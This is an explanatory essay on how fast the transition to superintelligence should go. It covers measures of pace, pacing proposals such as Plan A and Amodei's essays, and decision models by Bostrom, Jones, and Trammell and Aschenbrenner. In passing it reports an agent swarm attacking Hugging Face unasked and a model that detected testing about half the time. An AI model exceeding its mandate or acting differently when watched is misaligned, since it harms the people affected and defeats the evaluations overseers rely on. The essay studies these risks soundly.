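# How Fast Should the Transition to Superintelligence Go, If Its Speed Can Be Chosen?

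## What choosing a pace means and how pace is measured

AI companies now use AI models to write code and run experiments for the researchers who are training the next model. If the models' share of that work keeps growing, AI systems may eventually do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They call it "full" when no human takes part. The industry had not reached that point by late 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its essay *When AI builds itself* that this step is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

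Takeoff is the period from when AI automates AI research to when it becomes superintelligent, meaning that it greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people expect a short takeoff because of a feedback loop in which a better model does better research, so its successor arrives sooner and does better research still. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that this loop is strong enough to make takeoff short, but he reports that believers expect it to take a year, months, or even days.

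The natural pace of takeoff is the speed it would have if nobody held it back. A target pace is the speed somebody proposes instead. Most proposals to go slower start from a worry that alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, may need more time than the natural pace allows. But a slower takeoff also delays the benefits people hope to get from advanced AI, above all cures for diseases.

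### A duration, a rate or a rule

Some proposals fix how long takeoff should last. The best-known is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. It proposes a verified deal between the United States and China under which superintelligence arrives in 2040, after roughly a decade of cautious development (summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, in the notes to their interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo). A duration is easy to state and compare, but it does not specify how progress is spread over the period. Nine years of standstill followed by one year of very rapid progress would also take a decade, and hardly anyone who asks for ten years wants that. Plan A therefore also proposes a pause in the mid-2030s at AI that matches top human experts, and a cap on economic growth of one doubling a year.

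That cap is a rate, the second thing a proposal can fix. A more common example is a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train one model. In a guide to the options, Rodriguez (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares this ceiling to a limit on how much fuel a car can use. The fuel limit works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

A proposal can also leave both length and speed open and set a rule for when to advance. Rodriguez describes checkpoints that work this way: once a model shows a dangerous ability, its developer must prove that it can keep the model under control before making anything stronger. The delay could be negligible if the proof is ready at once, or last several years if a problem takes that long to fix. This flexibility is appealing, but the rule is only as good as the tests. Safety testers found that Astra, OpenAI's flagship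 model of 2026, could detect about half the time that it was in a test. Checkpoints also tend to apply late, when a model close to the danger threshold already exists and could be stolen.

People who favour a rule can't be expected to say how many years takeoff should last, because that depends on how long the safety work takes. Those who name a number are in effect guessing how long that will be. Even Plan A's date is a guess of this kind, since the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

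### Four ways to measure pace

The simplest measure is the calendar time between two milestones, which depends heavily on the milestones chosen. Two from the AI Futures Project recur in this debate. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, and the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires it to be much better than the best humans. An older report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropic instead measured takeoff from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them, with a median of three years. That figure isn't directly comparable to an estimate of the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, because the two cover different intervals.

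Suppose that going from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI would take 18 months at full speed. Taking ten years would then be 120 ÷ 18, or about 6.7, times slower, and each calendar year would bring 55 days' worth of full-speed progress. The multiple depends heavily on the assumed full-speed duration. If it is six months, ten years is 20 times slower; if it is three years, only 3.3 times. Thomas Larsen, another author of Plan A, described the aim to Axios' *First look* (2026) as "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", which is ten times slower. The AI Futures Project's own forecasters allow for a wide range of durations. One of them set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulated takeoffs, and drew the maximum at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit at all.

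"6.7 times slower" compares the ten-year version with a full-speed takeoff, not with the present. A second measure, years of ordinary progress per calendar year, allows a comparison with the present. If a full-speed takeoff packed ten years of ordinary progress into those 18 months, the ten-year version would run at the ordinary speed. If it packed in thirty, the slowed version would still go three times as fast as AI research used to. Kokotajlo asks for "more regular-pace AI research", with progress every year, and in the Plan A scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Anthropic uses the same measure for a threshold in its safety policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The measure's weakness is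 that someone has to choose which years count as ordinary, and a slow stretch in that baseline makes everything after it look fast.

Capability indices give a third measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into one score, and the AI Futures Project put its growth in mid-2026 at 15 points a year. The scale is roughly logarithmic. In the Project's model, each tenfold increase in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) adds the same number of points. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a human. At 15 points a year, task length would double three times, growing by a factor of eight. A policy of "half speed" on the index, or 7.5 points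 a year, would still let task length grow by a factor of 2.8 each year.

Training compute is the measure that regulators could observe most directly, because it sits in large data centres. But it covers only part of what drives capability. Open Philanthropy's framework multiplies two things to get "effective compute":

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{physical compute}$$

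Here software means how much the algorithms get out of each chip. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 a year. If physical compute also grew 3.5-fold, effective compute would grow about 12-fold. Freezing physical compute would reduce that to 3.5-fold, which is half the speed on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that the freeze wouldn't slow software progress, but it probably would, since researchers also need compute for their experiments. The same paper uses OpenAI's forecasts of its spending to estimate how long slower compute growth would delay AI progress. The arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033, with longer delays for longer tasks. These dates are illustrative, and the paper presents them that way.

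Different measures of pace can give different results. In 2026, the index at Anthropic began to climb almost twice as fast, but the growth of training compute did not speed up, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed the change.

### The dispute over the natural pace

That finding comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that the rate had doubled, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use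 of its own AI. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's many warnings. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic had also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.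 He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster.

Naam reaches a very different view, mainly from figures that OpenAI published in September and November on its agents' success at real research work. He calculates that the agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at 80% reliability, after adjusting in their favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A similar chart from Google gives nine minutes. Estimates that convert index scores into task length are 33 and 41 times higher. He adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected, and that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. In his September essay, he had estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain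 itself.

Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. METR's headline number is a growth rate on well-defined tasks, while Naam's is a level of performance on messy ones. An index like METR's can climb twice as fast while agents still fail at an hour of messy work. METR also examined how much AI speeds up AI development, which matters more for takeoff, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. Naam's figures are public, though they come from other companies and cover less than a year. The newsletter writer Zvi suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outside observers may see less acceleration than METR did partly because it shows up clearly only when unreleased models are included. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

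More data may not settle the dispute soon. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions. The dispute matters for choosing a target pace because it affects how much a given target would slow takeoff. If Naam is right, takeoff might take many years even with nobody holding it back, and a ten-year target would sacrifice little because it would hardly slow anything. If the acceleration at Anthropic feeds on itself, the same target would slow takeoff drastically.

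### How the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the option to slow down, arguing that competition keeps each company and country from doing so alone, but they did not specify a speed.

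In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind. AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do; he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a lot from studying current models, and he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The extra year or two would delay the start of the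 dangerous stage, but he left open how long takeoff should last after that.

An Anthropic co-founder insisted that pacing AI development did not mean halting it. The first of his three steps was to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development.

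The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from 30 November, turned the position into principles for legislation. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. To limit the speed of full recursive self-improvement, he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes news. For the wider pace of progress, he prefers a rule to a fixed rate. Regulators would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, instead of capping compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide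 leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei's essay gives no values for the thresholds.

Some critics wanted more caution from Amodei, and others wanted more speed. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's approach depends on the belief that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Anyone who doubts that will think a year or two is too little. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead of a target pace, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to enact it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

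### The assumption of control

Asking which speed is best assumes that governments or developers can set the speed of takeoff and hold it there. At present they can't, as the employees said in July, and Plan A gives itself, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. The assumption is still useful because it separates the question of what pace to aim for from the question of whether anyone will achieve it, which people tend to confuse. Whoever builds the tools for controlling the pace will also need some idea of what pace to hold.

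The economist Noah Smith objected in November 2026 that such control would achieve very little. He argued that if there is a threshold beyond which AI improves explosively, slower progress would still reach it. Halving the rate might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. In his view, only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he does not believe anybody could bring about such a halt. Once the explosion began, he argued, alignment research would immediately fall behind.

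This is a good argument against a policy that slows AI down before takeoff and then stops controlling it. It is much weaker against controls that continue through takeoff, such as limits on compute or evidence required before each next step, because these would slow the takeoff itself. Such controls may be impossible to enforce, but that is a separate objection. Smith also argues that two or five years is a small gain, but that depends on how much safer each extra year makes the transition.

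The proposals in circulation differ in what they fix as well as in length.

| Proposed pace | What it fixes | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors | Anthropic, for itself, as Freedom Bunker reports |
| 60 to 90 days, extendable | The same wait, as a legal requirement | Amodei, as Diario TI reports |
| An extra year or two | Delay before models reach critical capability | Amodei |
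| About a decade | Length of the passage, with superintelligence in 2040 | Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it |
| Twenty years or longer | Length of the whole transition | Advocates of a change spread over decades |
| As long as the evidence takes | Rule for when to advance | Supporters of checkpoints, which Rodriguez describes |
| Never | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Casar and Sanders, as Common Dreams reports |

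## Risk that builds up with time and risk that comes with the transition

Anyone choosing the speed of the transition has to weigh how much safer each extra year makes it against how dangerous the extra year itself is. In chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that a delay affects differently.

State risk is danger that adds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example. If nobody can deflect them, the chance that one hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. Step risk is danger that comes with making a transition, however long one waits before making it. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest case. A misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous in 2040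 as in 2030 if nobody had learned anything in those ten years.

State risk is a reason to go faster if the transition leads out of the dangerous condition. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help to deflect asteroids and stop pandemics, so getting it a year earlier would mean one less year of exposure to those dangers. Step risk is a reason to prepare, which usually takes time, but it is not in itself a reason to hurry or to wait.

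### The simplest timing rule

Suppose the world faces a constant background hazard $m$, the yearly chance of catastrophe while superintelligence is not yet in use. The transition happens all at once, after a wait of $t$ years, and ends in catastrophe with probability $P$. If it goes well, all danger is over. Safety work shrinks $P$ at a steady rate $r$, the safety progress rate, so that $P = P_0e^{-rt}$. The chance of coming through is the chance of surviving the wait times the chance of surviving the transition:

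$$S(t) = e^{-mt}(1-P)$$

To see whether a little more waiting helps, differentiate:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = e^{-mt}\left[rP - m(1-P)\right]$$

The term $rP$ is how much transition risk another year of work removes. The term $m(1-P)$ is the chance that a background catastrophe in that year ruins a transition that would have gone well. Waiting helps while $rP$ is larger. But $rP$ shrinks as the risk does, and the best moment to go ahead is when the two terms are equal:

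$$P^* = \frac{m}{m+r} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{P_0(m+r)}{m}$$

Suppose the transition's risk starts at 20% and $r = 0.2$, so the risk falls by about 18% each year. If $m$ is 1% a year, the transition should go ahead once its risk has fallen to 4.8%, which takes about 7 years. The chance of survival is then 89%, compared with 80% without waiting. If $m$ is 0.1% a year, the transition should wait until its risk has fallen to 0.5%, which takes about 18 years, and the chance of survival is 98%.

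Both values of $m$ are in use, for different things. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that an individual has a 1% chance of dying each year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use 0.1% for the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore prefer waits of 7 and 18 years because one worries about individual deaths and the other about the survival of humanity. (Individuals may also gain much longer lives from superintelligence, which Bostrom's 2026 model of life expectancy takes into account.)

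The steady decline in $P$ is only a simplifying assumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with the more general rule that waiting should stop when the proportional growth rate of the chance that the transition goes well equals the background hazard, $m$. In the 7-year example, that chance has reached 95.2% and is growing by about 0.95 percentage points a year, a proportional rate of 1%, which equals $m$.

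The best wait depends only weakly on the background hazard $m$. Making $m$ ten times smaller added about 11 years to the wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual chance of human extinction from natural hazards alone is below 1 in 870,000. Even at that rate, the best wait is only 52 years.

Moderate errors in the length of the wait also make little difference. With $m$ at 1%, any wait between 4 and 10 years gives a chance of 87–89%. But waiting more than about 22 years would be worse than going ahead at once.

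In this model, a permanent ban on superintelligence is never best, no matter how dangerous the transition is. A constant background danger eventually kills everyone, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. This conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing except superintelligence could ever remove that danger.

The rule also suggests why the people who control the pace might go too fast. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would go ahead once the transition risk fell to 4.8%, while humanity as a whole, which faces a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction, should wait until it falls to 0.5%.

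### Cases that strain the distinction

The background hazard is unlikely to stay constant if the world waits with dangerous but not yet superintelligent AI already in use. Halting further development doesn't remove these systems. People can still steal or misuse them, and swarms of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face can still do things nobody asked for. If this adds two percentage points to an annual hazard of 0.1%, the best wait drops from 18 years to less than four. The best wait is even shorter if the hazard keeps climbing as the systems get cheaper and more people have them.

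This favours doing the waiting before such systems exist, if the safety work can be done then. But if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about strong ones, a lot of that work can't be done so early. Someone who shares his view has to accept a higher background hazard to get faster safety progress.

Other technologies pose a similar problem. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) combines these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and classes them as step risks. To someone deciding when to build superintelligence, they look like state risks because they accumulate during the wait. Spread evenly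 over a century, 8% is a little under 0.1% a year. But these risks accumulate only as biology and weapons research advance, so slowing AI alone would not delay them, while slowing all technology would. The same paper considers building superintelligence first to protect against the other risks, but warns that having less time for alignment could cancel the benefit.

A third kind of danger depends on the speed of the transition. Ten new models in one year may be more dangerous than the same ten over ten years, because people have less time to notice what went wrong with each. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making yearly danger proportional to speed raised to the power $\zeta$ (zeta). Going twice as fast halves the time spent in danger. If $\zeta$ is 1, the yearly danger doubles, so the total stays the same. If $\zeta$ is 2, the yearly danger quadruples, so the total doubles.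 If $\zeta$ is below 1, going faster lowers the total.

With $\zeta = 2$ and some background hazard, there is a best length for takeoff. Let $c$ be the speed-related risk of a takeoff squeezed into one year. A takeoff of $T$ years then carries a total risk of roughly

$$mT + \frac{c}{T}, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad T^* = \sqrt{c/m}$$

If $c$ is 10% and $m$ is 0.1% a year, the best length is ten years, with a total risk of about 2% instead of 10%. If $m$ is 1% a year, the best length is just over three years. This calculation gives a duration, which is what Plan A and similar proposals specify, while the timing rule above gives only a date for a single leap. Nobody knows $c$ for AI, or whether the exponent is anywhere near 2.

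Takeoff may also consist of many small steps. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects the structure of the problem to carry over. That depends on what happens between the steps. Twenty steps with a 1% risk each add up to a total risk of about 18%. If the risk of each step is fixed, the total risk is the same whether the steps take two years or forty, and only taking fewer steps would reduce it.

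If developers learn from each step, a pause lowers the risk of later steps, and the timing rule applies to each step separately. The best schedule would then have long waits before the steps that study can make safer and almost none before the others. Each step also changes how fast risk builds up during the next wait. For example, a new model can lower that rate by speeding up vaccine design or raise it by helping people make pathogens.

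### Growth models in which speed is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic argument for speed in a 2020 working paper. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains it, faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but people also sooner become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. That means fewer dangerous years, so the total danger may fall.

The 2024 paper, written with the economist Philip Trammell, starts from a simpler model with only state risk. The yearly danger $\delta$ depends on the level of technology $A$ and on nothing else. Total danger over all time can then be added up by technology level instead of by year:

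$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances, and the chance of survival is $e^{-X}$. Because speed is in the denominator, moving faster through any range of technology reduces the total risk incurred there. This holds even if the range ahead is more dangerous than the present, since the world would have had to cross it anyway. If technology never becomes safe, $X$ is infinite and a temporary acceleration doesn't change the chance of survival. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would end in catastrophe.

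They expect technology to become safe eventually because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption to reduce danger. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, danger first rises with technology and then declines towards zero. In their simulation, the danger is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

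That gain is small compared with how much preparation could reduce the risk from the AI transition. In the worked example above, the first year of waiting cuts the transition risk from 20% to 16.4%. If safety work is anywhere near that productive, preparing is worth more than the faster growth. The growth argument is decisive only if waiting does almost nothing for AI safety.

The result also requires all technology to speed up together and policy to respond optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which safeguards improve with calendar time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then turn a finite total danger into an infinite one and reduce the chance of survival to zero. Takeoff could easily resemble this, with AI research speeding up while legislatures and safety institutions keep their usual pace.

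A reader's comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects to how the model treats stagnation. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the reader expects danger to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. If all future growth happened in an instant, the reader would expect a lot of danger, but in the model there is almost none. Both expectations treat danger as step risk, meaning risk that comes with the transition itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's treatment seems right for nuclear weapons, which stay dangerous even if nothing new is invented, but the reader's seems closer for the creation of superintelligence.

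They find that speed has an ambiguous effect on danger from the act of developing technology. Without a policy response, the direction of the effect depends on whether $\zeta$ is above or below 1. With an optimal response, faster growth can lower total danger even for some values above 1, because greater danger prompts greater sacrifices for safety. They admit that their model exaggerates how far one sacrifice can protect against many dangers. Wastewater monitoring can catch an outbreak from any number of experiments, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Similarly, security at a data centre may protect many AI models, but each model needs its own safety tests.

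The newer version of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) draws the more qualified conclusion that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, the best rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". This counts against stopping technology forever, but it leaves open whether takeoff should last one year or thirty.

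### How much risk extra growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending the world. He estimates that Americans today value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. This multiple rises as they get richer. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which here is 10% divided by 1%, or ten.

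How long that takes depends on $\gamma$ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. In a second model, AI carries a one-time risk at the moment of adoption, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI use at 1% risk a year | Total risk accepted over those years | Largest one-time risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves mortality |
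|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-time model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in the first model is not to use the AI at all, for all of these values of $\gamma$. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide when risk rises as AI makes the economy grow. If a parameter like $\gamma$ is above 1, very little existential risk is acceptable, however fast the growth.

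The "years" in Jones's first model measure how intensively people use the AI, though they are easy to misread as a recommended pace. He assumes for simplicity that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that his models implicitly set $\zeta$ at 1, so the speed of development before the stopping point has no effect on total risk. Jones offers a view on how far to go and what risk to accept, but not on how fast to go.

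Jones calculates the largest acceptable risk by comparing adopting AI with never adopting it. A transition that is better than never adopting AI may still be worse than the same transition two years later, so a risk below his limit is not enough reason to proceed immediately. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, and that his calculations apply once it can't. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include economic growth from sources other than AI and pauses for safety work. Both additions weaken the case for accepting high risk.

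Jones's most surprising result depends on the same now-or-never choice. Giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious if AI only raises consumption. But if AI also halves mortality, giving more weight to the future makes them willing to accept far more risk, about 90% in one of his examples. This is because many future generations would live longer with AI, and rejecting it would deny those longer lives to all of them. A delay would deny them only to the generations that die before it ends.

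### The case for very long delays

Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) takes an impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later. If humanity could one day fill many star systems, each year of delay would forgo an enormous number of lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk still matters more than speed, because an existential catastrophe would forgo all of those lives. If the future could last a billion years at a steady level of value, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, about the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. By this measure, even a very long delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk slightly.

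People who reject the impersonal view needn't accept this, since they don't count it as a loss when a life never begins. But even those who accept it can't simply wait ten million years, because humanity might not survive the wait. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting add about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the percentage point of safety they were meant to gain. If only natural hazards remained, the same gain would be worth a wait of at least 8,700 years. The argument therefore supports waiting that long only if the world has already dealt with its other dangers, including those from existing AI.

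## The interests of people now alive

If superintelligence arrives in a thousand years, everyone alive today will have died without it. This hardly matters on the impersonal view but matters a great deal on the person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by the interests of people who already exist. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out what this view implies and finds that people now alive would often gain from an early launch, even if it carried a high risk of killing them all.

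### Launching now or never

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have used, because the patient will die soon without surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and almost everyone else now alive will die within decades.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. That is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The only choice is between launching now and never launching. With a probability $x$ that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy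 if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad x < 97.1\%$$

The general version allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length:

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life before and after. The threshold rises to 98.6% if life afterwards is twice as good, and falls to 33% if a successful launch adds only 20 years of life and does not improve its quality.

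Like Jones's largest acceptable risk, the threshold comes from a comparison with never launching, so it doesn't settle when to launch.

### Waiting for safety work

Bostrom therefore adds safety progress, with the same starting risk $P_0$ and safety progress rate $r$ as in the simple timing rule. A launch after $t$ years gives people an expected

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-P_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

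years of life. The first term is the time they live while waiting. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the years that follow. The best wait is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{P_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

The simple rule gives almost the same answer if the background hazard is an individual's chance of dying, 2.5% a year. In the table, safety progress of 10% means that each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

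| Safety progress per year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

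(For a 95% risk and 1% progress, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years, but a commenter on the forum where he posted the paper noticed that the formula gives 31.4.)

Long waits are best only if the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, the launch becomes much safer within a year or two, so a longer wait adds little. Very slow progress reduces the risk too little to make up for the years people lose by waiting.

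Even after the best wait, a lot of risk can remain. Under the formula, the best time to launch with 10% progress is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, however high it started. With 50% progress, the threshold is 3.4%.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes what people value. The next table follows two cases through these changes, both with safety progress of 10% a year.

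| What people value | Best wait at 20% starting risk | Best wait at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all equal | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, with life twice as good after launch | At once | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth a little less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, most of the 1,400 years are worth almost nothing today, but the next few decades keep much of their value. Launching puts those decades at risk, and discounting makes the possible gain smaller, so waiting becomes better.

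If life after the launch is also much better, discounting has a second effect: impatient people want the better life to start soon. Which effect is larger depends on how much better it is. In Bostrom's model, discounting shortens the wait if

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0} > 1+\frac{m_0-m_1}{r}$$

With 10% safety progress, discounting favours speed if life after the launch is at least about 1.23 times as good as before. With 1% progress, life has to be about 3.4 times as good. If the starting risk is 50%, safety progress is 10% and life becomes twice as good, the best wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

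Even an enormous improvement in quality of life can't justify every launch. Once life after the launch is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and a hasty launch lowers that chance. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, waiting is always better while the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

The last row of the table accounts for people's caution about risk. Counting years equally makes a 1,400-year life 35 times as valuable as a 40-year life, and few people seem to value life that way. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this with a utility function in which extra life adds less and less value, and takes the strength of the effect, 0.26, from research in health economics.

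That is fairly mild caution. Without discounting, someone with this utility function would refuse the coin flip but still risk a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Suppose a more cautious person would accept at most a 10% chance of death for the same gain. The same kind of utility function implies that this person would accept up to about a 42% chance of death for 1,400 years, if the alternative were never launching. So realistic caution could lower the 97% threshold a lot but still leave it high.

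Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety progress speeds up once the system exists, which leads him to recommend building it quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it.

### How much depends on very long lives

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would bring radical life extension, or how soon. Bostrom's timing result depends on a large gain in life expectancy, but life expectancy could be far below 1,400 years and the result would still hold. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, his formula gives a best wait of 8 months if life expectancy after launch is 1,400 years. The wait would be 2.5 years if life expectancy were 200 years, almost 11 years if it were 60, and still nearly 5 months if it were a million.

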